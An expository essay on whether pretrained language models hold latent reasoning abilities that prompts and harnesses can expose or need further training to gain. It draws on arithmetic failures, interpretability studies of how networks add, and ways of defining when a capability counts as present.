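# Whether Pretrained Language Models Hold Latent Abilities That Scaffolding Can Expose, or Must Be Trained Further to Reason

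## Two explanations of why a language model fails at reasoning

A large language model is a program that developers train to predict how text continues, by adjusting billions of numbers inside it. It can answer questions, write software and prove theorems, but it also fails, sometimes on problems far easier than ones it solves. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model often has the ability it fails to show, and a better prompt, or a program that calls the model many times, can bring it out. The other is that the ability is absent or only roughly formed, and further training is needed to develop it.

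Long multiplication is a convenient test case because the right answer and the way to reach it are undisputed. Suppose someone asks a model for 3,847 × 6,259 without letting it write out any steps. The product is 24,078,373, but the model writes 24,091,373. The length, the leading digits and the last digit are right, but the middle is wrong. The middle digits take the most work to compute. The last digit needs one small product, 7 × 9, and the first digits follow from a rough estimate, but the thousands digit needs four products (7 × 6, 4 × 2, 8 × 5 and 3 × 9) and a carry of 11 from the columns to its right.

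The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that models struggle most with middle digits, and attributes this to superficial pattern-matching in place of an arithmetic algorithm. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) had the small open model Qwen3.5-2B multiply without writing out intermediate steps. It got 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and across all the sizes tested, its wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1%. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that Llama 2, an older open model, correctly and confidently gave the first digit of 592 × 392 but got the last digit wrong, though finding it requires only 2 × 2.

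A model answers "without working" when it states the answer without first writing out intermediate steps. It reads text as tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and keeps what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that its developers adjusted. To produce a token, it runs the text once through a fixed stack of layers. This forward pass gives a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling rule picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and the model runs its next pass on the lengthened text. Each pass does about the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard. Wei (2026) points out in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that one pass has a fixed depth and that every token the model writes gives it one more step. A model that must state the product at once therefore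 has to do all the carrying in the few passes that produce the digits.

Models have become much better at multiplying long numbers. GPT-4 solved 59% of three-digit products, 4% of four-digit ones and no five-digit ones, according to 2023 figures repeated in *How Do Humans Write Code?* (2024). *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July 2026) tested newer models on four-digit products with no written steps. GPT-5.2 solved 33%, Claude Opus 4.5 72%, GPT-5.5 98.5% and Qwen3.5-397B 99%. The strongest models can multiply much longer numbers when they are allowed to write at length. In *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product of up to 20 digits right, and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

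### Three repairs

If the failing model gets 24,078,373 when asked to write out the partial products and add them up, it could do each small step all along. It still may not have been able to do them all in one pass, since writing out the steps gave it many more passes to work with. The request may also have supplied the method. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the prompt works through 39 × 44 in full before it poses 62 × 79. Before further training, Qwen3-8B wrote both partial products correctly, 558 and 4,340, but added them to 4,858 instead of 4,898. After reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards right answers, it added them correctly.

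Some models do not benefit from writing out their reasoning. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in Mohsenvand's comparison, solved 23 of the 220 sums and products when it answered directly but only 3 when it reasoned in writing first.

Giving the model a calculator also corrects its answer. This shows that the model can recognise a multiplication and copy two numbers into the right place, but not whether it can multiply, because the calculator does that part.

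Mohsenvand's system falls between a calculator and written steps. An ordinary program lays the problem out on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time, and the model returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. Without training, Qwen3.5-0.8B got 12 of the 2,446 possible steps right, and eight solved examples in the prompt raised that only to 158 of 2,380. After training on the steps it got all of them right, and with the program ordering them it solved all 220 problems. The untrained model's failures are weak evidence that it lacked single-digit arithmetic, because they occurred in one format, small pictures of a kind it had not met before. When Bolton and colleagues gave the same model some 17,000 multiplication problems as plain text, about half of them two digits by two, it answered 60.8% correctly.

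The last repair is to train the model on many more products, though examples alone may not be enough. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small network on four-digit products and their answers, and its accuracy stayed below 1%. A network with six times as many layers did no better. The small network reached 100% after they added the written steps to the training data and then removed them a few at a time until none were left. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) had already found that a model can learn to answer directly with the right data and training regimen. But the gain can be limited to the length covered in training, as in a result Wei cites of 99.9% on five-digit products.

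A language model's success at reasoning after further training is little evidence of whether it had the ability before. The training may have taught the model a new procedure, or it may have made a procedure that the model rarely used its default.

### How developers train a model, and what they build around it

Most of a model's training is pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token in enormous amounts of text and developers adjust its weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. This produces a base model, which continues documents but has not been trained to follow instructions. Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, a late stage on selected data that often includes written-out reasoning, so a recent base model has usually been trained on a good deal of step-by-step problem solving.

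All training after that is post-training. Some of it is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce examples of good answers. Developers call this distillation when a stronger model wrote the examples. The rest is reinforcement learning, or RL. In the kind of RL that matters most for reasoning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely.

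A scaffold is anything outside the weights that shapes how a model runs, such as a prompt, a sampling method, a tool like a calculator, or a program that calls the model repeatedly. Eliciting an ability means getting a model to show one it already has, rather than teaching it a new one. Researchers disagree about when an ability counts as already there, or latent.

### The two arguments

Researchers tend to defend one or two steps of these arguments at a time, so each list combines claims from different people. The elicitation view is as follows.

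1. **Procedures.** Pretrained networks hold specific, reusable procedures.
2. **Non-use.** Many failures happen because the model does not call these procedures, or does not combine them.
3. **Light aid.** An outside aid that adds little information can call and combine them.
4. **Parity.** The result can be as reliable as what further training buys, at lower cost.

Some network can approximate almost any function, but this doesn't establish which functions training finds, so the procedures premise needs further support. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing it in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They point out that a behaviour which appears after post-training may have been available before it. Their main experiment fixes the first two tokens of a base model's reply, roughly a paragraph break and "Okay", without changing the weights. On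 500 competition mathematics problems, this raised the score of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, from 42% to 78%, while a version trained with RL scored 75%. The two tokens contain no mathematics, so they give the model very little help.

People who build software agents take the parity premise further. The blog post *Agent Harness Engineering* claims that a decent model with a great harness (the industry's word for a scaffold) beats a great model with a bad harness. Measured gains on a single model can be large. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 45.3% to 61.6% on a test of finding information on the web once it could write code to filter what its tools returned.

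The scaling view has four steps as well.

1. **Approximation.** Training finds approximations to reasoning.
2. **Growth.** The approximation improves with more computation, more data and more RL.
3. **Overtaking.** Hand-built scaffolds carry human knowledge that does not transfer to new tasks, and better models overtake them.
4. **Larger runs.** Reliability therefore comes with larger training runs.

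The near-miss multiplication answers are natural evidence for the approximation premise, because an answer 1% off looks more like an estimate than a procedure with a mistake in it. The best-known advocate of the growth premise is Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Brown (2026) attributes the progress since 2019 primarily to scaling data and compute.

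The overtaking premise comes from the "Bitter Lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods which exploit more computation keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. Some of its support comes from people who build scaffolds. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and these become outdated as models improve. The company's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended long tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could hold, so they added resets to the harness. They give this as an example of an assumption that was outdated once they ran the same harness on Claude Opus 4.5. In another post, an Anthropic engineer recalls that prompts and harness design raised Claude's performance well above its baseline until both hit ceilings, and the engineer responded with a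 new harness that used several agents.

The two explanations are compatible in many respects. A network can hold approximate procedures, and a larger training run may add procedures for a scaffold to use. Brown gave a reason to expect both in a June 2025 podcast, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He argued that a pretrained model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps it, and that a pigeon that thought about chess for a thousand years would play no better. The 0.8B model that did worse with written steps is consistent with this argument. The explanations conflict over whether a light aid can match further training and whether its advantage lasts when the next model arrives. Both sides also cite RL as support, since it may build an ability or only make the model use one it already has.

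### The word "scaffold"

The term "scaffolding" is a metaphor taken from the structures put up around a building. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, calls the term fuzzy and uses it only for code around a model, not for anything that alters the model's internals. The site says the origin of this usage is unclear and gives *PromptChainer*, a paper on linking prompts through a visual program, as an early example.

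In April 2023, when hobbyists were wiring GPT-4 into loops such as AutoGPT, the researcher Beren Millidge compared a scaffolded model to a computer whose processor is the model. The prompt is the working memory, a searchable store of text is the disk, plug-ins are the drivers that connect the machine to the world, and the scaffold is the program. Millidge proposed measuring speed in operations, with one operation for roughly every 100 tokens of output, and put GPT-4 at about one operation per second. In this comparison, a wrong answer may come from a fault in the program or in the processor, the same question that arose with multiplication. Millidge also noted that a processor's operations are exact while a model's are unreliable and loosely specified, so long programs would need better models or heavy error correction.

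AISafety.info notes that scaffolds alone did not quickly bring models to general intelligence, although some people had expected them to. By 2026 the agent industry preferred the term "harness" to "scaffold", and *Agent Harness Engineering* credits Viv Trivedy with the phrase "harness engineering".

### What turns on the answer

If light scaffolding improves reasoning as much as further training, a laboratory should spend more on tools, prompts and computation when the model is used; otherwise it should spend on bigger training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, relayed an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning (RL) phase of its reasoning model R1, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining one model. Epoch AI concluded that RL budgets could grow by orders of magnitude and bring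 much better results. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is less hopeful. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more computation during use typically takes 10,000 times more RL computation. If so, most further gains will have to come from letting models write more each time someone uses them. That would favour spending after training, though on longer answers and not necessarily on better scaffolds.

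The question also matters for safety testing. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, and the test measures the model together with whatever scaffold the testers used. AISafety.info argues that testers should push a model to its limits with scaffolds, because users will build them anyway, and because latent abilities are the ones that matter for danger and prompts alone rarely bring them out. In the web-search result, for example, a tester who left out the filtering step would have recorded 45.3% for a model that could reach 61.6%. If the scaling view is right, such gaps should shrink as models improve, and most new dangers would arrive with a new model, when testers are already looking for them.

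## Whether trained networks contain algorithms

The elicitation view starts from the claim that pretrained networks contain specific, reusable procedures. The universal approximation theorem shows that some network can approximate almost any function, but this doesn't determine what a given trained network computes. The theorem therefore doesn't support the common objection that a neural network is only a function approximator, so there is no particular reason to expect a procedure inside it.

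### What universal approximation leaves open

George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved versions of the universal approximation theorem from 1989 onwards. Take any continuous function over a closed and bounded range of inputs, and choose a margin of error as small as you like. Some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin over the whole range. Its output has the form

v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

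where x is the input, σ is a fixed curve with a bend in it, and the v's, w's and b's are the weights. Each term is one neuron. A single neuron contributes only a bend or a step, but a sum of enough of them can follow any continuous curve.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It gives no practical limit on N and does not cover inputs outside the range. It also does not specify how the network gets its answers. For example, a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 could store all 10,000 sums or combine the numbers by some general method. Both networks would approximate the same function equally well, and testing them on those sums would not distinguish them. "Blank approximator" is therefore a fair description of an architecture, the arrangement of layers before training. A trained model has particular weights that compute one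 function in one way, and researchers have to look inside to find out which way.

Sceptics can cite the same gap. *Augmenting Language Models with Composable Differentiable Libraries* (2024), an anonymous conference submission, argues that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, is not guaranteed to recover a program and often settles for statistical shortcuts. It adds that one pass through a transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, can at best approximate an algorithm with a highly parallel circuit. It proposes writing exact programs directly into weights and attaching them to a Llama model. The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that training found no algorithm, though it is a good reason to check. The limit on a single pass matters much more for long computations than for short ones, such as adding two small numbers.

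### How to tell an algorithm from a table

It is reasonable to say that a network contains an algorithm if its internal activity represents the algorithm's intermediate quantities, changing one of those quantities changes the output as it would in the algorithm, and the method works on inputs that were not in the training data.

To work out 226 − 68 = 158 on paper, a person borrows a ten to compute 16 − 8. If they forget to take that ten away from the next column, they get 168, which is ten too high. The borrow is an intermediate quantity, and changing it has a predictable effect on the answer.

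A lookup table for subtraction stores 158 as the answer to 226 − 68 without computing it, and has no answer for a pair that nobody entered. A collection of heuristics lies between a lookup table and an algorithm. One rule might raise the score of every answer from 150 to 180, and another might favour even answers when both numbers are even. The collection produces 158 because more rules favour it than any other answer. These rules also apply to pairs that never came up in training, so the collection generalises to some extent, but no part of it carries out a subtraction.

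Researchers look for intermediate quantities in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. These come from attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which transform the information at a single token. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity, such as a sum, from the activations. It can show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can try *patching*, in which they run the model on two prompts, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as expected. In *ablation*, they set some activations to zero or to an average value and measure how much worse the model performs.

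A large language model's enormous training text surely includes many two-digit sums, so it is hard to test whether the method works on new inputs. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small network on examples they choose.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. They used 113 numbers instead of 12, so 50 + 80 gives 17. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and started with no information about the numbers' order.

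The trained network placed the numbers around a circle and added them by rotation. Its input layer turned a number a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so that 113 steps bring the point back to where it started. The middle of the network then combined the two points with the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

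sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

which give the point for the sum without ever computing the sum as an ordinary number. Finally, the output layer scored every possible answer c by

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b, give or take a multiple of 113.

A single circle does not separate the answers well. With k = 14, the right answer to 50 + 80, which is 17, scores 1, but the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because 25 is eight steps from 17 and eight steps of that size make almost exactly one full turn. The network solved this by using five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with k = 35, 25 scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

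This network meets all three conditions. Nanda and colleagues found the intermediate quantities by reading the neurons' output along particular directions. For k = 14, one reading was 44.6·cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)sin(wb), which is nearly a multiple of the right-hand side of the first identity. The sine and cosine of the sum explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in these readings. When they removed any of the five frequencies from the output, the network's errors grew. When they removed everything except the five, the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, fell by 70%, so the rest had slightly worsened the network's predictions. The intact network was almost always right on pairs it had never seen, but it did worse than random guessing when they deleted the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines.

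How the network learned the rotation method is just as relevant to the argument about blank approximators. During roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised its training examples. Over the next 8,000, it built the rotation method, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed poor. That accuracy rose sharply only afterwards, as weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. So the same network fitted the same examples first with something like a table and later with an algorithm. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, it never made the switch.

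Training does not always produce the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later researchers named the rotation method the Clock and found that other training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. Networks without attention also used far more frequencies than transformers did.

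Researchers can also miss an algorithm by analysing a network in the wrong terms. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), small networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime number do it by adding on a circle, as networks trained on modular addition do. Researchers had previously looked for circles in the multiplication networks, but they found almost every frequency in use and concluded that the method was different and less interpretable. Multiplication can be done by addition because every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of a single base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which leaves remainder 1, as 8 does. When the numbers were arranged by exponent instead of by size, the analysis showed only a few clean frequencies.

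### Addition in pretrained language models

These small networks were trained extensively on a single task. A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and it might learn it quite differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three open models. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. In all three, the activations for a number followed a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The number 27 sits at 7 on the 10-step circle, with the odd numbers on the 2-step circle, and at its own position along the line.

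To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activations for the right one. The genuine activations raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34 points. A reconstruction from the helix's nine components raised it by 7.21, a general-purpose compression with as many components by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The nine helix components therefore carried most of the information the model needed.

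They then traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the final token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. This is the Clock algorithm with a linear component added. They could not isolate its central step, which combines the two helices, but they suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities. The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B than for the other two models, and the helix did worse than the general-purpose compression on division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

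In 2025, Anthropic researchers described Claude 3.5 Haiku as doing addition along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for exact digits. For 36 + 59, a rough estimate in the nineties and an exact final digit of 5 would be enough to give 95. This is an algorithm of a sort, though not the one children learn, and it works only if the estimate is within a few units of the answer. The near-miss products in the multiplication example are what one would expect if a model used a similar method on a problem too large for that method.

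The best evidence of reuse comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 with the same base-10 mechanism that it uses for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 into February. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, which suggested that the model would instead find the answer by rotating around that circle.

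Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activations between the two kinds of question. When they took activations from layer 18 during "6 + 8 =" and inserted them into a question about months, the model answered February, about as reliably as it answers such questions without the insertion. When they instead inserted activations from a question about months into an unrelated sum, the model output the predicted total in over 60% of cases, counting those where 114 appeared in place of 14, and it never output a month.

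A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that layer, accounts for most of the layer's contribution to ordinary addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. All but one of the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays or hours were also among these 28.

The model answered 82% of the month questions correctly when the offset was at most a year. With longer offsets it failed on questions such as "twenty months after October", but there the patching experiment recovered the correct running total, 30, in 63% of attempts. The model had done the addition and then failed to turn 30 into June. This is close to an ideal case for the elicitation view, since the network contained the right intermediate result but gave the wrong answer. However, the step that failed was the conversion, and Feucht and colleagues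 did not analyse how the model does that. They studied one model and three kinds of cycle, and only questions that count forwards.

### Copying and patterns

Copying is a better test than two-digit addition of whether a pretrained model's methods work on new inputs, because the training data probably included most two-digit sums. Many transformers contain *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", these heads make "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". Researchers identify induction heads using sequences of random tokens repeated once, where stored associations between particular words would not help.

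Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked in Llama3-70B for a mechanism similar to copying but more abstract. They showed the model two examples of a pattern in randomly chosen words, such as "cup moss cup" and "lamp sky lamp", followed by an unfinished third, "fern coin". The answer is "fern", which can't be predicted from statistics about ferns and coins. The model got 95% of such problems right.

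They found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in early layers compare the words in each example and mark the last one by its role, in effect as "same as the first" or "same as the second". Heads in the middle layers use the roles in the two finished examples to predict the role of the missing word. Heads in late layers then fetch the word with that role in the unfinished example.

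To test whether the first two groups carry roles rather than particular words, they built pairs of prompts that ended each example with the same word but followed different patterns, and copied the heads' outputs from one prompt into the other. For a small number of heads, this shifted the model's answer towards the word that the other pattern called for. When they removed the highest-scoring heads of any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero, but with low-scoring heads they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect. Scores for the middle group had a correlation of only 0.13 with scores for ordinary induction heads, so the middle group was not just copying.

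Still, the roles are not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the early and middle heads kept some trace of the particular words. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model probably implements an approximate version of the procedure. They suggest this is one reason language models sometimes reason better about familiar content than about unfamiliar content with the same logical form. The mechanism does not seem limited to one model. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that a model the researchers trained themselves developed three heads in its first layer with the same signatures as the early heads in Llama3-70B.

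### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, nearly the same set as Kantamneni and Tegmark, but reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each push the answer slightly in the right direction, rather than on an algorithm or memorised answers.

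"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" identified the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic, which accounted for 96% of its performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. Plots of each neuron's response to every pair of numbers showed that one neuron was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180. Others responded to numbers in some range, to a particular remainder, to a digit pattern or to two equal numbers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule.

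The rules also predicted which problems would be most affected by removing neurons. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model's mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules, since the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. But on the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons added slightly less to the score of the correct answer.

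Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that the model switched methods at any point, as the modular addition network did. They infer that better mathematics may require fundamental changes to training and architecture rather than adjustments to a finished model. That conclusion favours the scaling view's approximation premise.

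The two accounts of addition are closer than they look. A neuron that responds whenever the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 10 is a heuristic in one account and a point on the circle of ten in the other. The accounts disagree over whether the neurons form an organised whole. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules, but Feucht and colleagues report results that such a combination gives no reason to expect. They found that the 28 addition neurons fall into separate groups, one for each repeating period, and that the outputs within a group add up like arrows to point at the correct position on that period's circle. They could also change the model's answers about months by setting the position on these circles directly, using directions learned from ordinary sums, although this took a signal ten times its normal strength.

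The description of an approximate algorithm seems better supported for small-number addition in Llama-3.1-8B, but not for multiplication and division. The helix explained those operations less well, and Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Researchers may not yet have analysed these operations in the right terms, as happened with modular multiplication, but that possibility is not evidence of an algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

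Even a bag of heuristics can be reusable. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama base models the same calculations as bare arithmetic, as Python code and as word problems. On 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3.2-1B got 21.0% right as bare arithmetic, 48.2% as word problems and 73.3% as code. So, with the same weights, it solved at least half of the problems as code but failed them as bare arithmetic. The larger Llama-3-8B got 75.4%, 65.3% and 96.9% respectively.

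The most important neurons overlapped substantially across the three formats. Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved as code but failed as bare arithmetic, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication, while copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the model using a different one.

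The repair is weaker evidence of unused ability than it seems. The transplanted activations come from late layers at the final token, where a probe can already read off the answer, so the transplant may only copy the correct answer from one run to the other. It shows that the last part of the model can use a correct result, but not that the failing run could have produced one. The accuracy figures are better evidence because they don't depend on transplanted activations.

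Some writers on AI forums extend the heuristics picture to everything a language model does. In their account, a model is an enormous table of shallow circuits. Each circuit recognises a kind of situation and supplies a fitting continuation, and what looks like reasoning is a series of lookups. They argue that gradient descent favours this outcome because it makes whatever small change helps most with the examples at hand, so it tends to produce many narrow fixes and is unlikely to find a general method that would only help later.

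The Pythia results fit this argument, since the rules built up steadily and nothing more general replaced them. The modular addition network is a counterexample, because gradient descent moved it from memorised answers to a general method. That method covered every possible input even though the network had a single layer, so a shallow circuit need not be narrow. Shallow circuits can also add up to a longer computation when a model writes out its steps, because later passes can use the activations of earlier ones. How reliably models do this over long procedures is a separate question, and a harder one for the elicitation view.

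### What a random network can do

The opposite danger is that a loose enough test will find algorithms everywhere. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas left the inside of a transformer at its random starting values and trained only the input layer, which turns tokens into activations, and the output layer, which turns activations into scores. These networks could still do arithmetic and check whether parentheses balance. LSTMs, an older type of network, could not do the algorithmic tasks when trained this way.

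The result makes some sense given the circle method. Much of the method's cleverness is in placing the numbers at the right angles and reading the answer off a circle, which the input and output layers do. The middle of the network only has to multiply sines and cosines, and a large random mixture of neurons can plausibly approximate those products. The outer layers also have plenty of room for learning. In a network the size of Nanda and colleagues', they hold about 29,000 adjustable parameters, more than twice the number of possible sums.

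If "contains an algorithm" meant only that someone could train new outer layers to bring the behaviour out, an untrained network would contain arithmetic. The elicitation view's first premise would then be true but would not tell us what pretraining contributes. Random networks did need more parameters and could hold less information than fully trained ones, so training the inner layers clearly helps. But anyone claiming that a light aid has exposed a hidden ability has to account for how much the aid itself could have learned.

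This objection doesn't affect most of the evidence from pretrained models, because those models answer with their original layers. Findings that depend on trained tools need more care. Feucht and colleagues, for example, searched for up to 16 directions in the activations that would make their patching work, and such a search can create the structure it appears to find. Their strongest results are partly protected against this, because directions they found with ordinary sums also worked on months, a task those directions had not been fitted to, and removing the 28 neurons involved no further training.

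The premise therefore holds in a limited form. Pretrained language models contain approximate procedures for some short operations, such as adding small numbers, copying, and applying a pattern to new words, and they use at least the addition procedure for several kinds of question. The evidence does not show that they contain exact algorithms that work on inputs of any length, and it comes mostly from models of 6 to 8 billion parameters that are now several years behind the best. It also does not directly support the idea that models store a whole mathematical argument as a procedure, as opposed to the small steps within it. It does show that a model can compute the right intermediate result and still give the wrong answer, as Llama-3.1-8B did when it computed 30 but failed to answer June.

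## When an ability counts as already present

Since researchers can make even an untrained network add, the elicitation view needs a definition of "latent" that excludes some abilities. People commonly count an ability as present if the model gets the task right sometimes, with the right prompt, or after a little training. All three criteria include cases that almost nobody would want to count.

### Getting it right sometimes

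Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 200-token proof is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. They conclude that an ability requires reliable success, and that UNIFORM has very few abilities.

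Nobody could run UNIFORM for long enough to be fooled by it, but a milder version of the problem affects a common way of scoring language models. Researchers sample k answers to each problem and count the problem as solved if at least one answer is right. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

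For any p above zero, this approaches 1 as k grows.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), often used to test language models, has 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A blind guess is right with probability p = 0.001. With 256 guesses per problem, pass@256 is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%, which is three or four problems on the exam. With 1,024 guesses it is 64%. If a model can't solve a problem but can narrow the answer to 50 candidates and guess among them, p is 0.02 and pass@256 is 99%. So a high score at a large k may reflect only a rough idea of the answer's size.

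The formula also hides differences in reliability, since a model that is right 2% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time both score above 99% at k = 256. Pass@k is still informative when p is well above the rate for guessing. If the answer is hard to guess, as with a proof or a long program, even a p of 1% is good evidence that the model can do something relevant. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, one near zero, below which a problem is effectively out of the model's reach, and a higher one, above which the model solves it dependably. A correct answer to a problem between the two may be luck. The choice of the higher threshold is a matter of judgement.

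### What the selector adds

A score at k = 256 also depends on whoever picks out the right answer. Picking one of N options supplies up to log₂ N bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the options left. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 numbers, so it takes just under 10 bits to specify. A selector who knows the answer and chooses among 256 guesses can supply 8 of those bits, which is why a guesser who knows no mathematics can get credit for nearly a quarter of the problems.

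Selecting anew for each problem can supply far more information than selecting once. Picking the best of 256 answers on each of 30 problems supplies up to 240 bits. Picking the best of 256 prompts and using it on every problem supplies up to 8 bits in total, however many problems there are, which is less than the information in the answer to a single AIME problem.

Selecting once can still mislead people if they measure the result on the problems they used to select. Suppose 300 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 50%, and someone tests each on 100 problems. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 64% by luck, but only about 50% on new problems. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) avoided this in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, where they repeated an earlier experiment on random changes to a model's weights. For each model they tried 300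 random changes, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of problems, and tested those on a separate set. On grade-school mathematics, about a fifth of the 20 still helped on average, and for 6 of the 18 models none did.

Some selectors work without access to the answer. A proof checker can pick the one valid proof out of a million attempts at a theorem that nobody has proved, supplying up to 20 bits. The proof is real, but the ability to find it belongs to the model and the checker together. One way to estimate the model's share is to replace the model with a random generator or a much weaker model. UNIFORM with a proof checker, for example, would not find a proof of any significant length.

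### Getting it right with the right prompt

A model does much better with some prompts than with others, so it seems fair to judge it by its best one, provided that prompt doesn't supply the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a prompt that does: it tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore restrict the definition to "reasonable" prompts, which don't themselves provide the ability. For translating single words from French, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not.

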